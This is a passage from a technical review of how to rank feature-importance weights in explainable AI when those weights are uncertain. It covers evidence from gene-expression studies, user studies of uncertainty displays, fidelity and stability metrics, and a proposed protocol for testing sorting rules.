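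The P-value does badly partly because it depends on an estimated standard deviation, which is very noisy in small samples. With three samples per group and about 13,000 genes, the most extreme gene will by chance have an estimated standard deviation only 8% of the true one. Its t-statistic is then more than 12 times as large as it should be, which can put an unremarkable gene at the top of the list. In another laboratory, a different gene will be the extreme one. Ranking feature weights by dividing each one by its spread across a handful of refits has the same weakness.

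The combined rule is easy to apply to feature weights. It removes features from the chart if their intervals include zero and sorts the rest by the magnitude of their point weights. In the running example, no interval includes zero, so the order remains A, B, C, D.

Critics objected to the way the project measured success. Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007), in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, called its analysis of reproducibility inadequate and discussed the problems of using correlation coefficients for this purpose. A more basic objection is that a reproducible list may be reproducibly wrong. Imagine 10,000 genes, of which 100 really change by 0.5 units. The standard error is 0.1 for these and for most others, but it is 2 for a further 100 genes that do not change at all. Two laboratories each list their top 50:

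| Ranking | Genes shared by the two lists | Genes that really change |
|---|---|---|
| Fold change | About 25 of 50 | None |
| Ratio to the standard error | About 25 of 50 | All 50 |

The fold-change lists contain only noisy genes, because half of these show a difference above 1.3 by chance. The lists still share about half their genes, since both laboratories draw from the same 100 noisy ones. Ranking by the ratio selects from the 100 genes that change and produces the same overlap, so the two rules would look equally good in a study that only counted shared genes. The example assumes that each laboratory knows the standard errors, which favours the ratio.

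*Evaluating methods for ranking differentially expressed genes*, from 2011, measures reproducibility separately from accuracy, which it measures by the AUC. The AUC is high when truly changed genes are near the top. The MAQC researchers had also checked accuracy by comparing the arrays with TaqMan, a different technique that many regard as the standard.

The statisticians Witten and Tibshirani compared fold change with a modified t-statistic in 2007 and argued that the choice depends on the biological question. Fold change suits researchers interested in the absolute size of a change, while the t-statistic suits those interested in its size relative to the noise. On this view, researchers cannot choose between the two by asking which is more reproducible, because they measure different things.

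### What the different outcomes can show

The studies disagree partly because success meant something different in each. Every outcome they used can support a particular conclusion about an order, and each also has a way of rewarding a poor one:

| Outcome | Where it was used | What a good result can show | How a poor order can still do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted signals | RoSHAP simulation | The order finds features that matter in the data | It lists features that the deployed model ignores |
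| Prediction with the selected features | RoSHAP on real data | The selection is useful for a new model | It picks substitutes for the features the first model used |
| Accuracy after removal and retraining | VarGrad | The removed pixels held information that is hard to replace | It removes compact patches |
| Fall in score without retraining | Percentiles, 2020 | The network responds to the removed pixels | It creates images that confuse the network |
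| Agreement with a known location | Percentiles, 2021, and electrical signals | The weights are where an expert would look | It misses a watermark that the network relies on |
| Overlap between repeated lists | Gene expression | The order is stable | It repeats the same errors |

Fidelity requires testing a ranking against the behaviour of an existing network, and only the fall in score without retraining does this. Only the overlap between lists tests stability. None of these experiments measured both for the same order, so none measured reliability in the sense a loan applicant would need. The 2020 result favouring low percentiles concerns fidelity on images, while the result favouring fold change concerns gene lists, which were more stable when ordered by magnitude. Both results can be right, because a ranking that subtracts the spread may find the pixels a network depends on and still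 change more between sets of refits than a ranking by average weight.

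## How do unstable rankings mislead users, and does showing uncertainty help?

An unstable ranking does harm when someone relies on a feature's position that could easily have been different. How often that happens depends on how readers use rankings, which only studies of people can establish. Fewer such studies exist than tests of the rankings themselves, and most examine uncertainty about predictions rather than feature weights.

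### What readers take from a chart

Scientists who publish feature weights mostly rely on the order. For the first version of *Confident Feature Ranking*, posted in July 2023, Neuhof and Benjamini looked at articles from 2021 in Nature-group journals that mention "feature importance". Every article either named only the top k features or treated the relative size of the weights as an implicit ranking. Their examples are a model of risk for COVID-19 patients in emergency departments and a study of long-term scenarios for solar power. They do not state how many articles they examined, so the finding is evidence of a habit more than a measure of how common it is. This habit is their main argument for giving intervals for ranks, since a reader who uses only the order gets little from an interval for the weight.

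Researchers who test whether people understand an explanation tend to treat the magnitude order as the right answer. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), participants read explanations of predicted cancer risk and named the most important feature. If they named several, the answer counted as correct when the first one had the largest absolute contribution. A participant who noticed a near-tie and mentioned the slightly smaller feature first would have been marked wrong. *Why not both?* (2023) also asked participants to pick the most influential feature for a person's profile. A good score on such a question shows that someone can identify the feature with the largest contribution, but not that they can judge whether it would still rank first if the explanation were computed again.

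Expertise does not seem to protect people from accepting inaccurate explanations. Slack and colleagues say people are often too eager to accept them, and part of their evidence is a 2020 study of data scientists by Kaur, Nori and colleagues.

### Four mistakes and what they cost

The mistake most closely tied to instability is reading a near-tie as a real difference. In the bike-rental example, working day usually ranked above month, but their order reversed in 29% of new samples. A claim that working day matters more than month would therefore fairly often reflect chance in the sample. Chart scaling can make this worse. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) observed that SHAP's plot still draws a long bar for each feature when all the contributions are small. Eight participants, who had done comparatively well on the task, complained that the changing scale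 had misled them.

How much this mistake matters depends on what the reader does next. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), participants saw the weights of a scoring algorithm as a bar graph and divided their time between features such as a LinkedIn profile. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points to it, each of the next four added 2.5, and any further hour added 1. Suppose two features have weights of 0.30 and 0.29, and someone has eight hours. Spending four hours on each raises the total score by 20 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.29 = 11.8. Spending all eight on the first raises it by only 30 × 0.30 = 9.0, and if noise reversed the ranking, spending all eight on the second would raise it by 30 × 0.29 = 8.7. Someone who puts every hour into the top-ranked feature therefore loses 2.8 points compared with splitting the time, and a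 reversed ranking adds only 0.3 to that loss.

A chart that stops at a fixed number of features can also mislead users, because the feature just below the cut-off may be as important as the one just above it. Using the COMPAS data, Neuhof and Benjamini ranked a random forest's features by permutation importance, which measures how much the model's error grows when one feature's values are shuffled. With 300 cases and 100 shuffles, four features were candidates for the top three, with two competing for third place. Models trained on each possible top three scored about equally well, so a developer who wants a smaller model loses little by picking either feature. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing the one with fewer missing values. But the omission could mislead an auditor, because a feature left off the list looks as if the model hardly uses it.

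People can also act on the wrong feature. In the simulated loan data of Caraker and colleagues, retraining could change the top reason for 43% of refused applicants. An applicant told that the main reason was their debt-to-income ratio might spend a year paying off debt, then apply again after the lender has retrained the model. The explanation may have been faithful to the old model and still have been poor advice. Large errors do more harm than near-ties. Under the scoring rule above, eight hours spent on a feature displayed at 0.30 whose true weight is 0.05 would earn 1.5 points instead of 9.0.

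Finally, a definite-looking explanation can make people trust a prediction they ought to question. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), participants did an image task with and without help from a model. With help, their agreement with the model's answers rose from 57% to 72%, and the study's measure of their uncertainty fell from 0.036 to 0.015. Much of this was reasonable, because following the model also made them more accurate. But agreement was high on some images for which the model was very uncertain, and some participants seemed to follow predictions that were demonstrably wrong. This happened mainly in the groups given example images as explanations, so it is indirect evidence about charts of feature weights.

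The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust without improving the final decisions. In another, people did not perform significantly better with explanations of individual predictions than with the model's confidence scores alone. If explanations often add trust but not accuracy, it seems sensible to display their uncertainty, though these results don't show whether doing so helps.

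### What BayesLIME's user study tested

The user study of BayesLIME, which puts a credible interval around each LIME weight, tested the quality of the explanations rather than the effect of showing people uncertainty. Slack and colleagues recruited 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science. They took 15 images of handwritten digits that a network had classified correctly and explained each one with seven different numbers of perturbations, from about 3 to about 3,000. They kept the LIME explanation with the highest fidelity score and the BayesLIME explanation with the best score for error uncertainty, their measure of the misfit between the linear formula and the model. Then they masked the most important parts of each image and asked the participants to guess the digit. A better explanation should identify parts that are more useful for recognizing the digit, so masking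 them should cause more wrong guesses.

People guessed wrong 25.7% of the time with LIME and 30.7% with BayesLIME, a difference that favours BayesLIME. The reported p-value is 0.028, but the reported standard error of 0.003 would put the two rates about twelve standard errors apart and make the p-value practically zero. Either the p-value or the standard error is presumably a misprint, so the strength of the result is unclear.

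More importantly, the participants saw masked digits but no intervals. Uncertainty only helped to choose which explanation to use for the masking, and even that choice did not depend on the width of the intervals around the weights. The test also measures which parts of a digit people need to read it, and a network may rely on other parts. The study provides modest evidence that an uncertainty score can help a developer select explanations, but no evidence on whether readers benefit from seeing the uncertainty.

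There is even less evidence from users for Calibrated Explanations. The abstract of Helena Löfström's 2023 dissertation, reproduced in the project's bibliography, *Citing calibrated-explanations*, mentions user studies but gives no results. The project's overview of its evaluations, *Theory & literature*, lists 25 benchmark datasets and no trial with users. This matters because Löfström and colleagues designed the ensured ranking to help users identify the most reliable explanations.

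### An experiment with uncertain weights

The most informative experiment, in *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), showed people the uncertainty of feature weights. Participants played quality inspectors at a winery. A system predicted each wine's score from five chemical properties, and participants accepted the wine if they thought its true score was above 50 and rejected it otherwise. All the wines were borderline, and half should have been rejected.

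The uncertainty came from known measurement error in the readings for alcohol and vinegar taint, which carries over to the weights. If the model's score depends strongly on alcohol and the alcohol reading is imprecise, alcohol's contribution to the score is imprecise too. Only the input varies, while the model and the explanation method stay the same, so this is neither sampling uncertainty nor refit uncertainty.

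Wang and colleagues compared a plain bar chart of the weights with three alternatives. One added a ± number to each weight, equal to half the width of a 90% interval. Another shrank the uncertain weights. To do this, they added a penalty to the quantity that LIME minimises:

λ · Σ (σᵢwᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the coefficient of feature i, σᵢ is the standard deviation of its measurement error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is greatest for large coefficients on noisy readings, so the regression shrinks them and gives more weight to features with exact readings. The last version combined shrunken weights with ± numbers. In both shrunken versions, participants could switch to the original weights by hovering over the chart.

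The analysis covers 131 people recruited online. Each used two of five versions, including one with no explanation, for 15 wines apiece, so roughly fifty people saw each version. They rated trust, confidence and helpfulness on a scale from −3 to 3, where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree". A dash means that the result did not differ significantly from the plain chart and that the text gives no separate figure:

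| Outcome | Plain weights | Weights with ± | Shrunken weights | Shrunken weights with ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | – | – |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Trust in the system | 1.35 | – | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | – | 1.74 | – |
| Helpfulness | 1.86 | – | 2.26 | 2.30 |

Adding ± numbers to ordinary weights made people about 20% slower and had no other detectable effect on average. Wang and colleagues had expected it to lower trust, but they detected no drop. They counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001, so they could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

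Shrinking the weights worked better on nearly every measure, but the paper is inconsistent about two of them. The text reports significant gains in correct decisions and confidence over the plain chart, while the table comparing results with hypotheses lists no significant difference for either. The gains in trust and helpfulness appear in both the text and the table.

The design also makes it hard to separate good decisions from following the system. Wang and colleagues selected only wines for which the system's score was on the correct side of 50. Someone who copied the system would therefore have been right 15 times out of 15, and people with the plain chart lost more than two points by overruling it. Anything that made people trust the system more would thus also make them more accurate. If some predictions had been wrong, the same increase in trust could have reduced accuracy. Wang and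 colleagues expect that shrunken weights would make people trust wrong predictions too much, but left this for later work.

The conclusion that ± numbers improve understanding has weaker support than the results in the table. The experiment did not measure understanding as an outcome, so the conclusion is based on separate interviews with 12 people, nearly all of them students.

### How people read a ± number

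Those interviews still show in detail what people do with an interval. Several interviewees found that the ± numbers helped them see where the uncertainty in the wine's total score came from. Before seeing them, one had assumed that the system's overall error margin was a random guess.

Other interviewees drew conclusions the numbers did not support. One widened his own margin of error after seeing the uncertainties of the weights, although the uncertainty of the total score was still ±1.9. He had counted the same uncertainty twice, since the weights' uncertainties only divide that total among the features. Another was puzzled that the weights' uncertainties did not sum to the total. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so uncertainties of 1.5 and 1.2 give a total of 1.9, not 2.7.

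A third interviewee used the interval to support what she already believed. The system gave vinegar taint a weight of −0.1 ± 1.0, but she thought the weight should be positive, so she added 1.0 to her estimate of the wine's score. Two more interviewees lowered their scores to allow for the low end of the interval, while another used the high end and raised his. Users could treat an interval in a ranking the same way. A loan officer who already suspects that income was the real reason for a refusal could use a wide interval to justify moving income to the top.

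Even the word "uncertainty" can confuse users. *FINCH* (2025) tested a tool that displays how features interact. Its participants had a lot of experience in machine learning, but they were confused at first because the word can mean several things, and one thought the tool was showing the uncertainty of the model's prediction. Intervals around feature weights can reflect sampling, refitting, measurement error or too little calibration data, so a label that just reads "uncertainty" will probably mislead some experts as well as lay readers.

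Showing more information can also make explanations harder to use. One of the wine interviewees preferred shrunken weights without ± numbers because the numbers were too much to take in. The 2025 survey cites a 100-person experiment by Narayanan and colleagues (2018) in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied. Wang and colleagues originally planned to draw each weight's full distribution as a violin plot, but many lay users in an online pilot could not learn to read these plots well enough to pass the comprehension test. In other pilots, which screened participants for their ability to read graphs, violin plots led to higher trust than the plain chart.

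People's attitude to uncertainty may also matter. When the chart had ± numbers, participants who said they tolerated uncertainty well gave scores an average of 2.1 points from the system's, compared with 3.6 for the less tolerant. This analysis was exploratory and used a few questionnaire items, but it suggests that an effect near zero could average out opposite reactions among readers, which fits the divided opinions in the interviews.

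### Recent studies of uncertain predictions

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly display uncertainty about something other than the feature weights. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, so the score did not prevent over-reliance. How much the score reduced over-reliance, if at all, is unknown because the experts never judged the images without it. When they also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, their confidence rose for correct predictions and fell for incorrect ones in two of the three kinds of case tested. Five people are too few to establish this effect, but the result plausibly suggests that knowing why a model is uncertain may be more useful than knowing how uncertain it is.

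*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares "interval" and "point" counterfactual explanations, which describe how a feature would have to change for the prediction to change. The interval is a range of feature values and does not express uncertainty about a weight, so the study does not test uncertainty displays. Interval explanations made participants rely on the system significantly more than no explanation did, while point explanations did not significantly increase reliance. The effect of interval explanations disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. The study measured reliance by what participants did instead of asking how much they trusted the system, which is also a better way to test uncertainty displays.

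Two studies compare presentation formats. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) gave one group accuracy percentages and another group the same percentages plus visual explanations, with 196 participants in total. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) presented the same local feature weights as coloured highlights in a data table, as a bar chart or as text.

### The sorting rule remains untested

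None of these experiments set out to compare two ways of sorting the same features:

| Study | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | The score used to select an explanation |
| Wang and colleagues | ± numbers and shrinking of uncertain weights |
| *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* | Number of features and how evenly the weights were spread |
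| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | Format of the weights, and whether people decided before seeing the suggestion |
| *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* | Visual explanations in addition to accuracy percentages |
| *Improving understanding and trust in AI* | No explanation, a point or a range of feature values |
| *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* | Explanation of the uncertainty in addition to a score |

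The comparison of formats may have incidentally changed the order of the features, since a bar chart can sort them, while highlights in a data table presumably leave them in place. But a table, a chart and a paragraph differ in so many other ways that the comparison could not isolate the effect of order.

The shrunken weights in the wine experiment come closer, because shrinking changes which bar is longest. In one of the paper's examples, alcohol's weight fell from 2.5 to 1.3 and vinegar taint's went from −1.2 to −0.5, while the weight of sulphites, which had an exact reading, rose from 0.9 to 1.4. By magnitude, sulphites moved from third to first and vinegar taint from second to fourth. The properties apparently stayed in the same rows of the table, so participants saw the bars change length but not position. They trusted the chart with shrunken weights more than the original.

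That is encouraging for anyone who wants to re-sort a chart by shrunken weights, since people would probably accept the new order, but they might accept it even if it was wrong. In one interview, the weight for alcohol had shrunk from −6.1 to −0.1, which hides the model's main reason for a low score. The wine model still responded to alcohol as before, and one participant noticed that the small weight no longer matched the wine's poor alcohol reading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that shrunken weights can mislead people about what the model uses, and they recommend using the original weights as the main display and the shrunken ones as a supplement.

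The results for ± numbers have limited relevance to ranking, because accepting or rejecting a wine does not require deciding which property matters most. The experiment therefore could not detect whether the numbers stopped people from reading a near-tie as a difference or from ignoring a feature below a cut-off. An interval might well help with those tasks, although it did not help with the wine decisions.

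In research on charts in general, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), whom Wang and colleagues cite, found that hypothetical outcome plots were better than error bars and violin plots for judging how reliable an ordering of variables is. These plots are animations in which each frame shows one random draw from the uncertain quantities. For the running example, each frame would show four bars, and B would be longer than A in about 29% of frames. Viewers would see the order change without having to compare overlapping intervals. If each frame comes from a single run of the explanation method, the animation also preserves the correlation between weights. It is still unknown whether hypothetical outcome plots are also better for feature weights, and a printed refusal letter can't include an animation.

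On a printed chart, the natural alternative is to write uncertain positions in words, such as "first or second". This avoids the arithmetic that confused the wine interviewees and shows directly that the order is uncertain, though readers could still think the uncertainty is about the prediction. Designers have little settled guidance, and the programme of a workshop organised by Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026) still included developing guidelines for communicating uncertainty.

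## How can one measure whether an uncertainty-aware order is more reliable?

A test of reliability has to measure both fidelity and stability for the same order. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found 362 papers that each proposed a new metric for explanations or a variant of one. But the order that scores best can depend on the metric, and several metrics give high scores to wrong orders.

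### Removing features from the input

In the most common tests of fidelity, a program removes features from a case in the displayed order and records the prediction. With n features, the deletion area is the average prediction along the way:

deletion area = (1/n) · Σ f(x without its top i features), for i = 1 to n

A good order makes the prediction fall early on the deletion curve, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds features from the highest-ranked down, so a large area is good. Sarpong and Commey consider it an advantage that these tests need only the model and no outside record of the right answer.

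Both curves suit signed orders better than magnitude orders. Suppose the prediction in the running example is a constant plus the four weights, so that A, B, C, D is the correct order by magnitude. The weights add up to 0.39. Deleting the features in that order changes the prediction, measured relative to the constant, to 0.09, −0.13, 0.02 and 0, an average of −0.005. Moving C to last place gives 0.09, −0.13, −0.15 and 0, an average of −0.048. This second order scores better even though it is wrong by magnitude, because C's weight is negative and deleting C raises the prediction. Adding up the absolute size of each step instead of following the prediction avoids the problem.

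A deleted feature also needs a replacement value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 explanation methods on ImageNet photographs and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They prove that this can happen even in a linear model. Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a coefficient of 1 and a value of 5. Setting each to zero lowers the prediction by 3 and 5 respectively, so the second feature should rank first. The order reverses if the same amount of noise is added to each instead, because noise in the first feature changes the prediction three times as much. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score came from steps where the image was still very unlike the training data.

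Sufficiency is the drop in the prediction when only the top features are kept, so a small drop is good, while comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are deleted, so a large drop is good. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two measures and the infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues can each rank two explanations of the same prediction in the opposite order from another of the three.

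An invented lender shows how. Its model gives a risk of 0.6 to anyone with a missed payment, high debt or both. A recent job change raises this to 0.9 but has no effect alone. For an applicant with all three, the two one-item explanations score as follows:

| Explanation | Risk if only this remains | Sufficiency | Risk if this is gone | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
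| Job change | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The missed payment does better on sufficiency, and the job change does better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of metric should be justified by how the explanation will be used. An applicant who wants to know which single change would lower the risk needs comprehensiveness, while an auditor checking whether the stated reason alone could support the refusal needs sufficiency. Whoever runs the test should choose the metric before seeing any results.

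Some metrics seem unreliable for any use. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods for models that read documents. They found moderate or strong agreement among several fidelity metrics, but judged monotonicity and a noise-based version of infidelity unreliable. A high deletion or insertion score can also result from tuning the order to that score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) computes orders by directly optimising the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, and scores them with two kinds of replacement because the results are sensitive to that choice. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which optimises the insertion curve, notes that the score measures the output's sensitivity only along the path of altered inputs used in the test.

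### Models with known weights

If the true weights are known, a program can compare the displayed order with the true order directly. These weights must describe the model, not the process that generated the data. Even if only income matters in the generated data, a network trained on them might rely on something correlated with income. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing synthetic data with handcrafted networks.

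Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure the true feature weights on a trained network instead. Their tabular data have three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They lower one feature by one step and take the change in the network's output as that feature's true weight. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the gradient scored 0.98, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

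This is weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than it looks, because the benchmark mostly shows that methods with different definitions of importance give different answers. The change in output for a tiny step is practically a gradient, whereas the tested versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP set features to zero. A real model with few features is a better source of known weights for testing sorting rules. Ten features form only 1,024 sets, so a program can calculate the exact Shapley values for a fixed background sample. These values use the same definition of importance as Kernel SHAP, so they can serve as the target for its noisy runs.

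### Accuracy after retraining measures the data

Hooker and colleagues tested VarGrad with remove-and-retrain scores, which rate an order as better when removing the features it ranks highest and retraining the model causes a larger loss of accuracy. Retraining seems to solve the problem of strange inputs, because the new model also trains on altered cases. But Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is no longer the one they explained.

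Scoring an order by deleting its top feature and retraining can favor an order that is wrong about the model it is supposed to explain. Suppose default depends entirely on the first of two unrelated yes-no features, but a badly trained model uses only the second. A faithful order ranks the second feature highest. It gets the worst possible score, because a model retrained without that feature learns the first one and is always right. An order that ranks the first feature highest gets the best possible score, because a model retrained without that feature can only guess.

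Song and colleagues use a similar two-feature case to prove that a ranking with no information about the model can beat one that identifies the model's features perfectly. They also blurred the importance maps of image classifiers. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with a variant called ROAD. ROAD fills the gaps with noisy estimates so that the mask itself reveals less (*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, 2024). Retraining accuracy is still a sensible outcome to measure when choosing features for a new model.

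### Kendall's tau and top-k overlap

To compare two orders of the same features, Kendall's tau counts pairs:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the orders A, B, C, D and B, C, A, D, two of the six pairs (A–B and A–C) are in opposite order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The top-2 sets, {A, B} and {B, C}, share one feature out of three, so their Jaccard similarity is also 0.33. Sengupta and colleagues turn both measures into disagreement scores, (1 − tau)/2 and 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, and keep them separate from deletion and insertion. If there are no ties, the first score is the share of reversed pairs, here one third. With ties, they use a corrected version of tau.

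Tau gives every pair the same importance. In a list of twenty features, swapping either the top two or the last two only lowers it to 0.99. Top-k overlap ignores the order inside the set and everything below the cut-off. Neither measure accounts for how much weight a mistake involves.

Both also need a comparison with chance. Two random top-5 sets from ten features have an average overlap of 0.35, so a score of 0.40 would be poor. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) includes random weights for this purpose. The random weights scored about zero on its rank-based fidelity measure. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on California house prices, but they scored 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality. This large difference between the datasets is a reason to compare sorting rules only on the same cases.

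### Stability without the model

Agreement between repeated runs measures stability, and a method can improve it by depending less on the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reliability index of 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after small changes to the input, the model or the data. An explanation that never changes therefore gets a perfect score, as it did under the earlier stability measure that *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) criticised.

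In the 2026 benchmark, mutual information, which measures statistical dependence between a feature and the model's output, scored consistently higher than SHAP and gradient methods. But it describes the whole dataset rather than individual cases, so some of its advantage may come from being the same for every case.

A sorting rule can make an order more stable without making it more accurate. Sorting by narrowest interval, for instance, can put the same unused features at the top on every run. Breaking near-ties alphabetically also adds stability but not accuracy. A simple check is to retrain the model on shuffled labels and explain it again. If the order hardly changes, it doesn't come from what the model learned. Testers should also report stability and fidelity separately, since averaging them could hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other.

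### Checking the intervals first

Before comparing rules, the tester needs to know whether the intervals are right. If those in the running example should be twice as wide, the correct lower bounds are 0.14 for B, 0.012 for D and zero for A and C, so D moves from last place to second. The ratio rule would keep its order, but it too would misrank features if only some widths were wrong.

To check intervals for sampling uncertainty, one can compute reference weights once with a very large number of samples, then run the method many times at its ordinary setting and count how often the intervals contain the reference weights. Slack and colleagues used a hundred times as many samples for the reference with BayesLIME, which is about right. The reference then has a tenth of the ordinary error, so correct 95% intervals would contain it 94.9% of the time. If the reference used only four times as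 many samples, correct intervals would appear to have 92% coverage, and if it used the ordinary number, 83%.

The number of repetitions also affects how precisely coverage can be estimated. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the coverage of 95% intervals ranged from 86% to 100% over 50 repetitions. The paper attributes the variation for features with no effect to chance, and all three figures below 90% concern such features. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) gives an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval with each coverage estimate. For 43 successes in 50, this interval runs from 73% to 94%. It excludes 95%, so chance is not an obvious explanation of the lowest figure, although one such result among twenty is less surprising. With 1,000 repetitions, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage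 points.

Intervals can have good average coverage but poor coverage for the top-ranked features. If twenty features have the same true weight and independent 95% intervals, the weight of the feature ranked first is usually overestimated, and its interval contains the true weight only 60% of the time. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) therefore proposes calculating coverage separately for each rank.

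Comparing interval widths is also fair only at the same coverage. Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* that widening the intervals can always improve coverage. They vary each method's settings and plot width against coverage, and the better method has narrower intervals at the same coverage.

Rank intervals need the same two measurements. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which every feature's true position lies inside its interval, and for p features with intervals from Lⱼ to Uⱼ the relative length is

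length = Σ (Uⱼ − Lⱼ) / [p · (p − 1)]

For the running example, the pairwise tests at α = 0.1 give rank intervals of 1 to 4 for A, 1 to 3 for B and C, and 3 to 4 for D. Their average length, as a fraction of the maximum of 3, is (3 + 2 + 2 + 1)/12 = 0.67. Intervals from 1 to 4 for every feature would always cover the true ranks, but they would have a relative length of 1 and contain no information.

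In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini took the true ranks in their simulations from a million cases and repeated each setting 100 times. Such simulations should include near-ties, because *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) found that an older simulation-based method reached its stated coverage only when the true values were far enough apart, and could fall far below it otherwise.

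For refit uncertainty, the reference is the average weight over several hundred retrained models. If an interval is meant to contain the weight from one new model, the tester should instead count how many individual new models have weights inside it.

### A controlled comparison of sorting rules

To find out whether the sorting rule makes a difference, everything else has to stay the same. For sampling uncertainty, the test could run as follows:

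1. Choose a model, a few hundred cases and the outcome that matters, such as the correct top three reasons.
2. Run the explanation method 60 times on each case and save every weight. Use 20 runs to build the orders and keep 40 for judging them.
3. Calculate the intervals from the 20 runs and check their coverage.
4. Apply every sorting rule to the same 20 runs. Include the order by mean weight and a random order, and add a single run with as many samples as the 20 together.
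5. Set any adjustable part of a rule, such as the prior for shrinkage, on other cases.
6. Score each order against the average weights from the 40 held-out runs, using tau, top-k overlap and the weight left out of the top k. Then measure fidelity on the model itself, with at least two replacement values.
7. Compare the rules case by case, and resample the cases to get a confidence interval for the difference.
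8. Repeat the test with smaller budgets, and once with the interval widths shuffled among the features.

An uncertainty-aware order must be compared with the order by mean weight, a baseline that the tests of RoSHAP lacked. VarGrad shows why this matters. It seemed to succeed, but averaging squared gradients over the same noisy copies of the input did about as well. For local weights, the baseline should use the absolute value of the mean, not the mean of the absolute values, because the latter can stay above zero even when a feature's true weight is zero. If such a feature's weight has a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs, its mean absolute value is about 0.08, no matter how many runs are averaged.

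Smaller budgets are necessary because, after 20 runs, the chance that A and B swap is below 1%, and all sensible rules will give nearly the same order. An uncertainty-aware rule can improve reliability most when there is only one short run, and a method such as BayesLIME supplies the intervals without repeated runs.

Shuffling the interval widths among the features tests whether the widths carry any useful information. If a rule does just as well after A and D swap widths, its advantage must come from something else in the formula.

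For refit uncertainty, 60 trained models replace the 60 runs. The models used to judge the orders should ideally be trained on separate data, because models that share training cases agree too much. The reference becomes the average over models, so the test shows which order best describes the training procedure.

### Scoring the four features

The running example shows how much the result depends on the true magnitudes. In one scenario, A was overestimated and the true magnitudes are 0.12 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.16 for C and 0.02 for D, so the correct order is B, C, A, D. In the other, the point weights were exactly right.

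| Rule | Order | Tau if A is 0.12 | Top-2 overlap if A is 0.12 | Tau if A is 0.30 | Top-2 overlap if A is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | A, B, C, D | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shrunken weight | B, A, C, D | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Lower bound | B, C, A, D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ratio | B, D, C, A | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first case, ranking by magnitude and ranking by the ratio give the same tau and the same overlap, but the ratio's mistakes are worse. The top two features by magnitude have a combined true weight of 0.34 out of a possible 0.38, while the top two by ratio have 0.24.

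One case can't decide between the rules, and a simulation of many cases can favour whichever rule shares its assumptions. If the true weights follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15, as the shrinkage rule assumes, the average tau is 0.72 for shrunken weights and 0.58 for magnitude. If the true weights instead scatter around the point weights, with no tendency towards zero, the average is 0.67 for shrunken weights and 0.81 for magnitude. The controlled test therefore uses real models and held-out runs.

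### Orders that leave some pairs undecided

Partial orders and rank intervals make fewer mistakes partly because they make fewer comparisons. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) therefore measures completeness and correctness separately. Completeness is the share of pairs that a method puts in order. Correctness is the gamma correlation, which has the same numerator as tau but divides by only the number of decided pairs. Plotting the error rate against completeness shows whether a method leaves out the pairs it would be likely to order wrongly.

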